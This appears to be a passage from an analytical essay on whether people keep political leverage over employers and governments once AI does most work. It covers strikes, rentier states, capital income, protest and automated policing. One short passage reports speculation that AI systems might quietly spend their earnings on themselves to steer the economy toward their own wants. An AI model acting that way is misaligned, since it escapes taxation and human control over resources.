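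A second study, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig's *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), covers mass movements against governments between 1900 and 2006. They recorded which group dominated each movement, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, peasants, or an ethnic or religious group, and then checked whether democracy followed. Democracy was more likely to follow a movement dominated by industrial workers than any other kind of movement, or no mass movement at all. The evidence for middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform.

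Dahlum and colleagues think industrial workers succeed because they want democracy and have the means to fight for it, including unions, political parties and links with workers abroad. Losses from strikes are only part of this explanation, and the study does not separate their effect from that of the other factors. If unions and parties matter most, some of the workers' advantage could outlast factory jobs, at least until those organizations lose their members.

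Workers may also be more willing to rise up when a dictatorship is already failing, which would make their movements look more effective than they are. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, describes tests that address this problem and tests that measure the movements in other ways. The result for industrial workers held up particularly well, and it was stronger in urban societies than in rural ones.

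Broad support seems to help too. Dahlum and colleagues contrast Tunisia after the Arab Spring, where organized labor belonged to a wide coalition and democracy followed, with Egypt, where the movement relied mainly on middle-class professionals and dictatorship returned. Tunisia's president has since taken most power for himself. Dahlum's *Joining forces* similarly compares two campaigns against El Salvador's government. A peasant campaign failed in 1932, while a strike by a broad coalition brought the government down in 1944. *Pillars of Protest*, a report for the Norwegian aid agency Norad, advises supporters of democracy to look for coalitions that can influence important economic sectors, although it calls the research scant.

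### If AI did nine tenths of the work

The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* gives a reason to doubt that workers would regain their power as they did after the first industrial revolution. Industrial machines brought workers together in cities and large firms, where they could organize, whereas advanced AI could replace them.

How much a walkout would cost once AI runs many functions depends on the work that people still do. Suppose a company takes in $1 million a day and has 1,000 employees, with ten people doing each of 100 tasks. AI then takes over 90 of the tasks, leaving 100 people to do the other ten.

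If the company can sell nothing until all 100 tasks are done, and only the 100 remaining staff can do the last ten tasks, a strike by those staff costs it the full $1 million a day. That is $10,000 per striker, compared with $1,000 when all 1,000 people struck together. The ten people who do a single task could also stop the company by themselves. Any team of ten could have done this before, but then a hundred teams could use the threat to demand a share of the company's money, and now only ten can.

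If the last ten tasks each add a little to sales but are not essential, a strike costs the company $100,000 a day. Each striker does as much damage as before, but together they can stop only a tenth of the business, so the company might decide to wait out the strike.

If AI could also do the last ten tasks, for $20,000 a day more than the workers' wages, a strike would cost the company $20,000 a day once the new systems were running. That is $200 per worker, so anyone who demanded a larger daily raise would lose the job. The workers have more leverage before the systems are running, because the company would lose $30 million if installation took 30 days. The company therefore has a good reason to install the systems before the next wage talks, even if it never intends to use them.

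Employers gain the most from automating the tasks that give workers the most leverage, so an essential job might not stay essential for long. Some could last because the law requires a person to do them, as when a doctor must sign a prescription. But the few workers with leverage would not necessarily use it to help anyone else. The company in the example could pay each of its 100 workers an extra $1,000 a day with a tenth of its sales, and would probably rather do that than give up a profitable system that harms its customers.

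Automation can weaken workers even when no employer replaces anyone. In *Robots or Workers?*, Leduc and Liu describe a firm that can fill an empty job by hiring a person or adopting a robot. The robot option strengthens the firm in wage negotiations. In a simplified example, a worker would produce goods worth 100 a day and could get 40 a day elsewhere. If the firm earns nothing from an empty job, the two have 60 to divide, and an equal split gives the worker a wage of 70. If a robot would earn the firm 40 after costs, they have only 20 to divide, and the firm hires the worker for 50 without adopting a robot.

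In the published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), Leduc and Liu use this idea to explain why American wages move so little while unemployment and job vacancies swing widely. When business is good, the threat to automate grows and holds wages back. They say this mechanism is consistent with empirical evidence, and they estimated an earlier version of the model to fit American data. But other causes might produce the same pattern, so the fit does not prove that the threat held wages back. Leduc and Liu also model individual wage bargaining and do not test whether the mechanism applies to strikes, though it should, since an employer who can replace strikers with machines has less to fear from a strike.

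### Contracts that limit machines

Workers who still control a chokepoint can use it to slow their own replacement, as American dockworkers have done. Containers eliminated most of the work of loading ships by hand, so a much smaller workforce now handles far more cargo. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas. President Joe Biden declined to ask a court to suspend the strike for 80 days. After three days the employers offered raises of about 62 percent over six years, and the union went back to work while talks about automation continued.

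The final contract, which members ratified in February 2025, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets employers bring in partly automated machines if they also guarantee jobs. Besides its leverage, the union had political help from Donald Trump, then president-elect, who publicly took its side against automation in December 2024.

On the Pacific coast, dockworkers made the opposite deal in 1960. Their union let employers introduce new machines in return for guaranteed earnings and better pensions. This protected existing workers well, but it gave up some of the jobs that might have given a later generation bargaining power. The Atlantic and Gulf contract keeps more such jobs, but only until it expires in 2030. By then, employers may have found ways to move more cargo through ports where the union has no members.

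Film and television writers were in a weaker position because studios had a stock of finished scripts. When about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work in May 2023, late-night comedy shows went off the air at once, but many productions continued. The pressure increased in July, when the actors' union also went on strike and filming largely stopped. The writers reached an agreement in September and ended their strike after 148 days.

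Under that agreement, studios cannot cut a writer's pay or credit by counting AI-generated text as a writer's work. They cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. The agreement does not forbid studios from using AI, and it leaves open whether they can train AI systems on writers' scripts.

In 2023 no AI system could reliably write a good screenplay, so the writers were bargaining about a future threat while studios still needed them. The agreement ran only until May 1, 2026, so the AI terms were up for renegotiation less than three years after the writers won them. The commitment problem applies here too, because a promise made during a strike is secure until the contract ends, and after that it depends on how much another strike would cost the employer.

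### The staff of AI laboratories

The companies that build advanced AI depend on a small number of people with scarce skills, so their employees might have more leverage over AI than anyone else. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and he returned within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. But the employees used their power to bring back an executive, and many of them had a financial interest in the company's success.

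Google's staff have used similar pressure over a question of public policy. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The employees had no way to hold the company to that promise, and in 2025 Google dropped it from its published principles.

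AI laboratory staff addressed the speed of AI development in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can inform the public and embarrass managers, but it does not stop work. Staff gain leverage from it only if the company believes that the signers might leave or stop working and that it would struggle without them.

That second condition is becoming harder to meet. "When AI builds itself" (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic produced this figure itself, and the amount of code is weak evidence of which work is essential. Anthropic's engineers still decide what to build and check the results. If nobody else can do that, each of them may have more leverage now than when they typed the code themselves, like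 the last 100 workers in the example. If Claude learns to do that work too, they will have very little leverage.

A walkout would also hurt a laboratory differently from a factory. Customers could keep using the existing models for some time, so the main harm would be a delay to the next one, which would matter most if rival companies kept working. Staff at a single laboratory could so make a strong threat, but carrying it out might only give a competitor the lead. A simultaneous walkout at every laboratory would slow the whole field, but each company would have less to fear because none would fall behind the others. Employees who want a slower pace would therefore need to make a joint demand and, while the next model still depends on them, win a promise that outlasts the strike.

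## Tax revenue and dependence on citizens' earnings

When people stop working, their employer loses money and their government loses the tax on their wages. Political scientists have long argued that this gives taxpayers power over the state. A ruler who needs taxes depends on people who can hide their income, work less or rebel, and bargaining with them is often easier than forcing them to pay. English kings let Parliament approve taxes partly for this reason.

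A rentier state gets most of its revenue from oil or similar sources and has little need to tax its citizens. The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to Iran in 1970, and later writers used it to explain why so many oil-rich countries were dictatorships. If foreigners pay for the oil, the ruler has little reason to bargain with his own people. He can spend some of the money on keeping them content and some on police.

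Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think governments treat ordinary people well largely because governments need them. They compare AI that could do most jobs to an oil field, since it takes enormous capital to develop and a few companies would control it. A government could fund itself by taxing those companies, and spending on schools would no longer bring in more tax through higher wages.

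They expect the problem to be worse than in oil states. Oil eventually runs out, which gives a country like Saudi Arabia a reason to build up other industries that need educated workers. AI would keep improving, and it could also replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state has to employ.

### How much governments rely on wages

Most rich countries still depend heavily on taxing their citizens' earnings. According to *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), taxes on personal and company income supplied an average of 36.4 percent of tax revenue in the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries in 2023. Company taxes made up 11.9 percentage points of that, so personal income taxes made up about 24.5. Social security contributions, which workers and employers pay on wages, brought in roughly another quarter of tax revenue. Some personal income tax falls on pensions and investments, so taxes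 on work probably came to a little under half of the total. Workers also pay sales taxes when they spend their wages.

Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, where they put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 percent and 75 percent. By that measure, it had not begun by 2024. The OECD (2025) reported that social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries that year. Revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of the 36, as governments raised tax rates on work.

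International tax figures arrive slowly. The OECD's 2026 *Tax revenue context* uses 2023 data for its average breakdown because several countries lacked detailed data for 2024. National budgets would show a shift in revenue sources sooner.

In a hypothetical country with a total income of 100, workers earn 60 and the owners of capital, such as shares, land and machines, receive 40. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, so it collects 18 from wages and 8 from capital. Wages supply 69 percent of its total revenue of 26. If AI then takes over much of the work, and workers' earnings fall to 20 while total income stays at 100, the government collects 6 from wages and 16 from capital. Its revenue falls to 22, and wages supply only 27 percent of it.

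The government can easily replace the lost revenue. Raising the tax on capital income to 25 percent would bring revenue back to 26. If AI also doubled the country's income, the government would collect 44 without changing either rate.

The government's financial interest in its citizens' work changes more. Suppose a school program that costs 1 a year would raise wages by 10 percent. It would pay for itself under the old division of income, bringing in an extra 1.8 in tax, but would lose money under the new one, bringing in only 0.6. Economic growth could make the program worth funding again, but only if wages grew too.

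The government would still depend on others for revenue. Owners of capital now supply 73 percent of it, up from 31 percent, and they can threaten to invest elsewhere. Rulers of oil states mostly avoid this problem because the state owns the oil. A government that taxed private AI companies would have to bargain with them, so the shift might move leverage from workers to shareholders without making the government more independent.

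Tax revenue from companies is also less steady than revenue from wages. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* attributes the falls in total tax revenue in Colombia, Korea and Norway in 2024 mainly to lower revenue from company taxes, which dropped by 1.1 to 2.2 percent of GDP. That gives governments some reason to keep taxing wages as long as people earn them.

### Whether oil prevents democracy

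The political scientist Michael Ross gave the oil theory its first broad statistical test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that those that relied more on oil exports scored lower on democracy five years later, after allowing for their income, religion and earlier score. By his estimate, a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. He also found some support for the explanations that oil states tax less and spend more on security forces.

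Ross mostly compared different countries with one another, so his results may partly reflect differences that existed before oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, and it might have remained one without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data on 168 countries, going back as far as 1800, to test whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They also compared producers with countries in the same region that had few resources. They found no long-run harm to democracy, and if anything a benefit.

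Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that studying the whole period together hides a break in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. They found that oil did hold democracy back after governments took over the industry and the money began to reach rulers directly. The timing fits the rentier argument, which is about money that rulers control. But the effect appears in only about three decades, when many dictatorships without oil were collapsing and those with oil mostly survived.

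Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) looks at oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on politics. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after 30 years. Few countries have found that much oil, which is roughly what Iraq started with.

*The Political Resource Curse* (2014), by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark, is the most useful study for judging the AI comparison because it separates two questions that the others tend to mix, namely how reliance on resources affects a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy and how it affects a democracy's chance of surviving. In data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, more reliance made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on the survival of democracies. Drago and Laine cite a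 similar finding by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

On this evidence, government revenue that does not come from citizens has helped dictators stay in power, at least since the 1970s, and has rarely destroyed an established democracy. This is more reassuring for the United States or Germany than Drago and Laine's comparison suggests, but less encouraging for people who hope China will become democratic.

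### Norway and Alaska

Norway is the standard example of a democracy that kept control of its oil money. It became independent in 1905, and all adults could vote by 1913, decades before companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry, says that by then it also had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that monitored the government. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

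Alaska depended on oil much more heavily. Companies found the state's largest oil field in 1968, nine years after statehood, and for decades oil paid for most of the state government's general budget. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put part of the oil revenue into a permanent fund. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund.

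Alaskans have fiercely defended their annual dividend from the state's oil fund. In 1999 more than 80 percent of them voted in an advisory ballot against spending the fund's earnings on government. But after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he could. Walker dropped out of his re-election race in 2018, and the winner had promised much larger dividends, which the legislature never fully delivered. Residents had thought of the dividend as theirs by right, but politicians now argue over it every year.

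David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects such arguments to take over politics if most people live on government payments. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he predicted that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, pressing for more money for their own group. This would make politics less stable and give governments more reason to keep citizens away from power. Alaska fits this prediction only in part. Its politicians fight over the dividend, but residents have mostly pressed for it together because everyone receives the same amount.

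It seems to matter whether parties, courts and newspapers exist before new money arrives, because people can then use them to contest who gets it. Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the 1990s under Teodoro Obiang, who had ruled since 1979, and his small circle took most of the proceeds. Oman was also a dictatorship when its oil money arrived, but it treated its people far better. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, note that the two countries had similar resource income per person. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

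Eibl and Hertog attribute generous public spending like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a rebellion, and had reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect citizens once AI made rebellions easier to detect and defeat. The commitment problem also applies, because Omanis received hospitals and schools but no power to remove the sultan if he changed his mind.

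A country can become a democracy after it becomes a major oil exporter. Venezuela was exporting large amounts of oil by the late 1920s, and it was a democracy from 1958 until Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled its democratic system after 1998. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil helped democracy last in such countries because the government could spend on the poor without taxing the rich. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the rich had less to lose from letting the poor vote.

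AI income in the United States or Norway would arrive after strong institutions had formed, as oil income did in Norway. But the Norwegian state still needed its people to staff its hospitals, police and army, and to pay taxes on their wages. Norway's success is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income from sources other than its citizens' earnings, but much weaker evidence that it could do so if most people's work had also lost its value.

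### Living on capital income

People who no longer earn wages might keep their economic power through the assets they own. Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help small groups seize power, makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes on the work of Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still receive income from the companies, land and data centers they own. They could also have highly capable AI systems invest that income for them.

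This would change if AI systems earned money for themselves. Davidson thinks they would probably save little, because it is easy to make more of them and their numbers would grow until their pay barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on. If they earned more than that, he says, governments could tax their income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

One commenter objected that competition does not stop some companies from earning more than their costs and growing, so some AI systems might do the same. They could also be as hard to tax as corporations, because they could pass off spending on themselves as business expenses. Davidson had not considered this, and agreed that such spending could shift the economy toward what AI systems wanted without being taxed.

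Davidson says that humans as a whole would keep their wealth, but also that only a small fraction of them own enough to live on, and he expects economic power to become much more concentrated. He largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that ordinary citizens would lose leverage over the state. His main disagreement with them is over whether the people at the top would lose control too.

Jan Kulveit had already warned that sharing out taxed AI profits would make people depend on the state. He replied under the post that owning shares would too. The property that people in Britain and the United States think of as secure, he wrote, is secure only because the state enforces their rights to it. If people lived on property and redistributed taxes, the state would become "a more load-bearing component of the system". He added that choosing investments is hard while the economy is changing quickly.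 People might also have no say over money that the state collects in their name, just as His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax office, collects money that the king does not control.

Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when property already depends on it completely. Another commenter answered for Kulveit that a single theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Duvenaud makes the same point in his interview. He says people can be fairly relaxed about politics now because even if they lose all their money, they can earn it back, but once their work is worth nothing, they may never recover from losing their capital.

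Suppose one person earns $50,000 a year in wages and $5,000 from $100,000 of savings, while a second has no wages and receives $55,000 from $1.1 million of savings. If a new government confiscates all savings, the first person's income falls by 9 percent and the second person's falls to zero. Both depended on the state to protect their property, as Davidson says, but only the second relied on that protection for their entire income. The second person is also more exposed to political risks short of confiscation, such as a tax that takes a little more of the savings every year.

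Many people would also struggle to acquire enough capital. Duvenaud points out that most of the big AI companies were private, so ordinary investors could not buy shares in them directly while their value was rising fastest. Stock market listings would let them buy in, but at prices that reflected past growth. He compares these investors to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

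To avoid reliance on the state, Davidson proposes taxing AI profits once, giving everyone a sum to invest, and letting them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new decision each year. He also expects the danger to develop slowly enough for people to understand it and respond. But voters in the invented country would be in a much stronger position to demand such a plan when their wages supplied 69 percent of the government's revenue than when they supplied 27 percent. If they waited for a clearer view of the danger, they could lose some of the leverage they would need to act on it.

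In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi gives a different reason to expect property rights to survive. He proposes letting AI systems own property too, so that they would come to rely on the property system and would not want to wreck it by killing people or stealing from them. This could protect people even if the government had no use for them, since other owners would have an interest in everyone's rights.

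The argument works only if an attack on one group's property makes other owners fear they will be next, which often hasn't happened. The United States took land from Native American nations throughout the nineteenth century, and settlers kept buying and selling that land with confidence.

Hungary's government recently took over the kind of compulsory savings that Davidson's plan would create. In late 2010 it told about 3 million members of private pension funds that they would lose their future state pension rights unless they moved their savings to the state. Nearly all of them did, transferring about $14 billion, and the government used much of the money to reduce its debt. Carmakers such as Audi kept investing in Hungary, and the governing party won the next election in 2014. Most of the people who lost their accounts were still working, so they still had wages.

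## Protest and the refusal to enforce orders

People without wages or savings to withhold can still protest in the streets. A protest can force a correction by embarrassing leaders, but only while they need the public's approval. As long as leaders rely on people to carry out their orders, it can also persuade police officers, soldiers and officials to refuse.

### England's exam algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus, including A-levels, which decide who gets into which university. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have earned and to rank the students in every subject.

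Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that most teachers had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Their estimates would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 percent to 13.9 percent in a single year. Ofqual therefore used a formula to predict how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. The formula started from the school's results in earlier years and adjusted them for how well the new students had done in previous exams. Ofqual then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them, so it was using a school's record as a proxy for what its students had learned.

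Suppose a school enters 20 students for history. The teachers propose four A*s, six As, six Bs and four Cs, but the formula allows two A*s, four As, eight Bs and six Cs. The students ranked 3rd and 4th drop from an A* to an A, those ranked 7th to 10th drop from an A to a B, and those ranked 15th and 16th drop from a B to a C. Eight of the 20 lose a grade without an examiner having looked at their work.

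The real results, released on August 13, were similar. Of 718,276 A-level grades in England, the formula lowered 39.1 percent, raised 2.2 percent and left the rest unchanged, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered.

Ofqual let teachers' grades stand in very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, and private schools had more of these classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points from 2019 at private schools, but by only 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large state colleges for students aged 16 to 18. The comparison looked terrible, although Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence of bias against students from poorer backgrounds.

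Students demonstrated outside the Department for Education the next day and burned their results in Parliament Square. The Good Law Project began legal action on behalf of six students. Scotland had already dropped a similar scheme on August 11. On August 17, four days after the results came out, the government abandoned the formula and gave each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. CNN's *UK government makes dramatic exam results U-turn after national outcry* (2020) reported that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said he was "incredibly sorry".

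The students had no work to withhold. The government had a majority of about 80 seats and did not have to hold an election until 2024. But the news about teenagers losing university places because of a formula got worse every day, and many of the government's own members of Parliament were hearing from angry parents.

Ofqual's formula was easier to challenge than most proxies. The harm came on a single morning, and students could compare the grade they received with their teachers' estimate to see whether the formula had lowered it. Ofqual had already collected those estimates, so ministers could use them to replace the formula's grades. Without them, students could only have suspected that something was wrong. In Christiano's example of a police force that suppresses complaints, the public has no second number to compare with the official one.

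The correction was also crude. It replaced one proxy with another, and the share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Some students had already lost their university places, and the Good Law Project expected universities to defer others for lack of room. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, later worried that fear of a backlash would lead public bodies to avoid statistical models, even ones that would have worked well.

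The students won without withholding labor, so protests like theirs could still work after automation, but only if leaders lose something when the public is angry with them.

### When soldiers and police refuse

In the summer of 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a rule that reserved government jobs for the families of independence fighters. The police shot at the crowds. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have been killed, most of them by the security forces. Reuters reported that the army chief and his generals then decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country the next day.

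The best-known evidence on such cases is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a country. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it reached its goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

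Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violence against unarmed people tends to backfire by bringing more people onto the streets and making soldiers doubt their orders. Changing sides is also less risky for soldiers when the protesters are not trying to kill them.

They counted defections only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and ignored ordinary desertion. In the 94 nonviolent campaigns they could analyze, defections multiplied the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by 46. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 33 percent chance of success without defections (odds of 1 to 2) would have about a 96 percent chance with them (odds of 23 to 1).

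But soldiers may also abandon a ruler because they can see he is about to fall. The data describe each campaign only in its peak year, which is not enough to tell whether the defections or the success came first, so Stephan and Chenoweth avoid claiming that defections caused the successes. They also expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no statistically significant difference. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defection by security forces. In several of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, the regimes seem to have lost their officials and civilian supporters instead.

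The choice of cases is another weakness. A movement that the police crush in its first week may go unrecorded, which makes nonviolent protest look more successful than it is. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this and asked experts to identify missing failures. According to *3.5% rule*, a Wikipedia article, the researcher Alexei Anisin still objects that the data omit failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent ones. The data also leave out most campaigns for social or economic reform, such as the American civil rights movement, so they offer little evidence about protests over a single policy like the exam formula.

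### How many people it takes

Chenoweth later observed that no government in the data had survived a campaign in which 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. Activists turned this into a target. In the 2020 paper *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth warned that the figure describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. Most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent, and Bahrain's movement failed despite drawing more than 6 percent of the population.

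Bahrain shows why a large crowd is not enough to make security forces refuse orders. Its ruling family is Sunni, and most of the protesters in 2011 were Shia. The government had recruited its security forces mainly from Sunnis, including many foreigners, and it also received troops from Saudi Arabia. Few of these men had relatives or neighbors among the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government has to be careful with the people it recruits its soldiers from, but Bahrain's rulers had avoided this problem without AI.

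Protest movements have also been losing more often. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers a larger set of 628 campaigns up to 2019. About 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded.

Chenoweth mostly blames the movements. The average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but has drawn 1.3 percent since 2010. Movements also now rely more on demonstrations and less on general strikes, which do more damage. Chenoweth accepts that governments may have become better at repression, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence, but finds the changes in the movements a more convincing explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because effective repression would also make crowds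 smaller.

The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth leads at Harvard's Ash Center, says that governments have defeated about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. This is much worse than the 2020 article implies, possibly because the lab counts only movements for democracy, while the article also includes campaigns for independence. Defeat is not always final, however. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) cites a study in which nearly 70 percent of 96 periods of democratic decline between 1900 and 2019 ended in authoritarian rule, but other research found that most countries whose democracies broke down eventually recovered, especially in the past 30 years.

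### Mass armies and political rights

Technology has already changed how many people rulers need to fight for them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew enormously in the nineteenth century because railways could move and feed them. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when accurate long-range weapons made huge numbers of soldiers less useful. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, made little difference to the share of people that states mobilized.

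Soldiers and their families used military service to make political claims. Von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and to 19-year-olds who had served in the war. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that conscription also made it easier to demand high taxes on the wealthy, because a state that sent poor men to die could hardly refuse to tax the rich. The top US income tax rate rose from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918.

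The United States ended conscription in 1973. By 1988 its top tax rate had fallen from 70 percent to 28 percent, although businesses and economists had pressed for lower taxes for other reasons too. Young men kept the vote after the army stopped drafting them. Americans had lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because 18-year-olds were fighting in Vietnam. This suggests that people can keep a right after the need that helped them win it has gone, while benefits that politicians must renew in every budget are easier to lose. But the government still needed those young men as workers and taxpayers.

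### Automated policing

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, tests whether AI helps governments prevent protest. It compares news reports of unrest in different parts of China with local governments' purchasing records. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition systems.

The places that bought the most facial recognition equipment were often the most restless to begin with, so counting later protests would not show whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, because some kinds of weather bring more people out to protest whatever the local government has bought. They found that such weather led to less unrest in places that had already invested more in facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software, for private customers as well as the government, and became more likely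 to export. Repression therefore helped pay for better AI, which could make further repression easier.

Because the study relies on news reports, better censorship could be mistaken for a drop in protests. Surveillance has also not ended protest in China. In November 2022, people in many cities demonstrated against coronavirus lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably only one of the reasons, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were hurting the economy. The police then used phone data and cameras to track down participants.

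If surveillance stops a crowd from gathering, it weakens both ways protest works, because there is no scene to embarrass the government and no soldier receives an order he might refuse. When a crowd does gather, automation can reduce the number of people who must agree to break it up.

A government might need 10,000 officers to control its capital during mass protests, when only one in ten would obey any order, including an order to shoot. It could then count on only 1,000 of them and would have to worry about what the other 9,000 would do. If cameras and armed drones cut the number it needed to 800, it could staff the whole operation with loyal officers, even though the share willing to shoot had not changed. Unless developers built the machines to refuse unlawful orders, the main check left would be the conscience of those 800 officers, whom the government had chosen for their obedience.

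The 800 operators would be powerful, since a few dozen of them could stop an operation or turn the weapons on the ruler. A ruler who feared a coup would have to keep them happy, and could afford to reward them well, much as the company in the strike example could afford to pay its last 100 workers handsomely. But this would give the ruler no reason to listen to the protesters.

### Suppliers, maintainers and allies

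A ruler with automated police would still need electricity, spare parts, software updates and money, which other people could refuse to provide. Chenoweth's account of defection includes civilians as well as soldiers. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the movement against apartheid. In Sudan in 2019, professional associations stopped cooperating with the government shortly before it fell.

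Some of this leverage comes from ordinary people's work. South Africa's business owners changed their position on apartheid after waves of strikes by Black workers, boycotts and foreign sanctions. If machines had done the work in the mines and factories, the owners would have had less reason to care about the strikes. Boycotts could still hurt companies. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion article, recommends boycotting technology companies that help governments suppress dissent and selling shares in them. But a boycott needs customers with money to spend, and a company that sells mainly to governments has few customers who might join one.

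Foreign allies can help a protest movement even where soldiers keep obeying orders. In November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre. Activists in the United States campaigned against military aid to Indonesia, and in 1992 Congress cut off funding for training Indonesian officers. Indonesia's longtime ruler, Suharto, fell in 1998. The next year his successor, under strong international pressure, allowed a referendum in which almost 80 percent of voters chose independence. The army had not refused to enforce the occupation, but Indonesia's government had found it harder to maintain.

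East Timor had waited more than 20 years, however, and may not be typical. Stephan and Chenoweth found that international sanctions had no effect on a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. Chenoweth later argued that foreign governments have mattered much less than mass participation and defections at home. Foreign allies can also rescue a ruler, as Saudi Arabia did in Bahrain.

Technicians and suppliers could also refuse, but their refusal would usually take longer to have an effect. When soldiers refuse to shoot, a crackdown can collapse that night. If the people who repair drones walk out, the drones may keep flying for weeks, which may be long enough to clear protesters from the streets. A supplier that provides a service over the internet can act faster by switching it off.

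In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its services after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's work for the Israeli military, so pressure from staff and reporters may have contributed. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to store them with Amazon. A government can get around a supplier's refusal if a rival will provide the service or if it can build the service itself.

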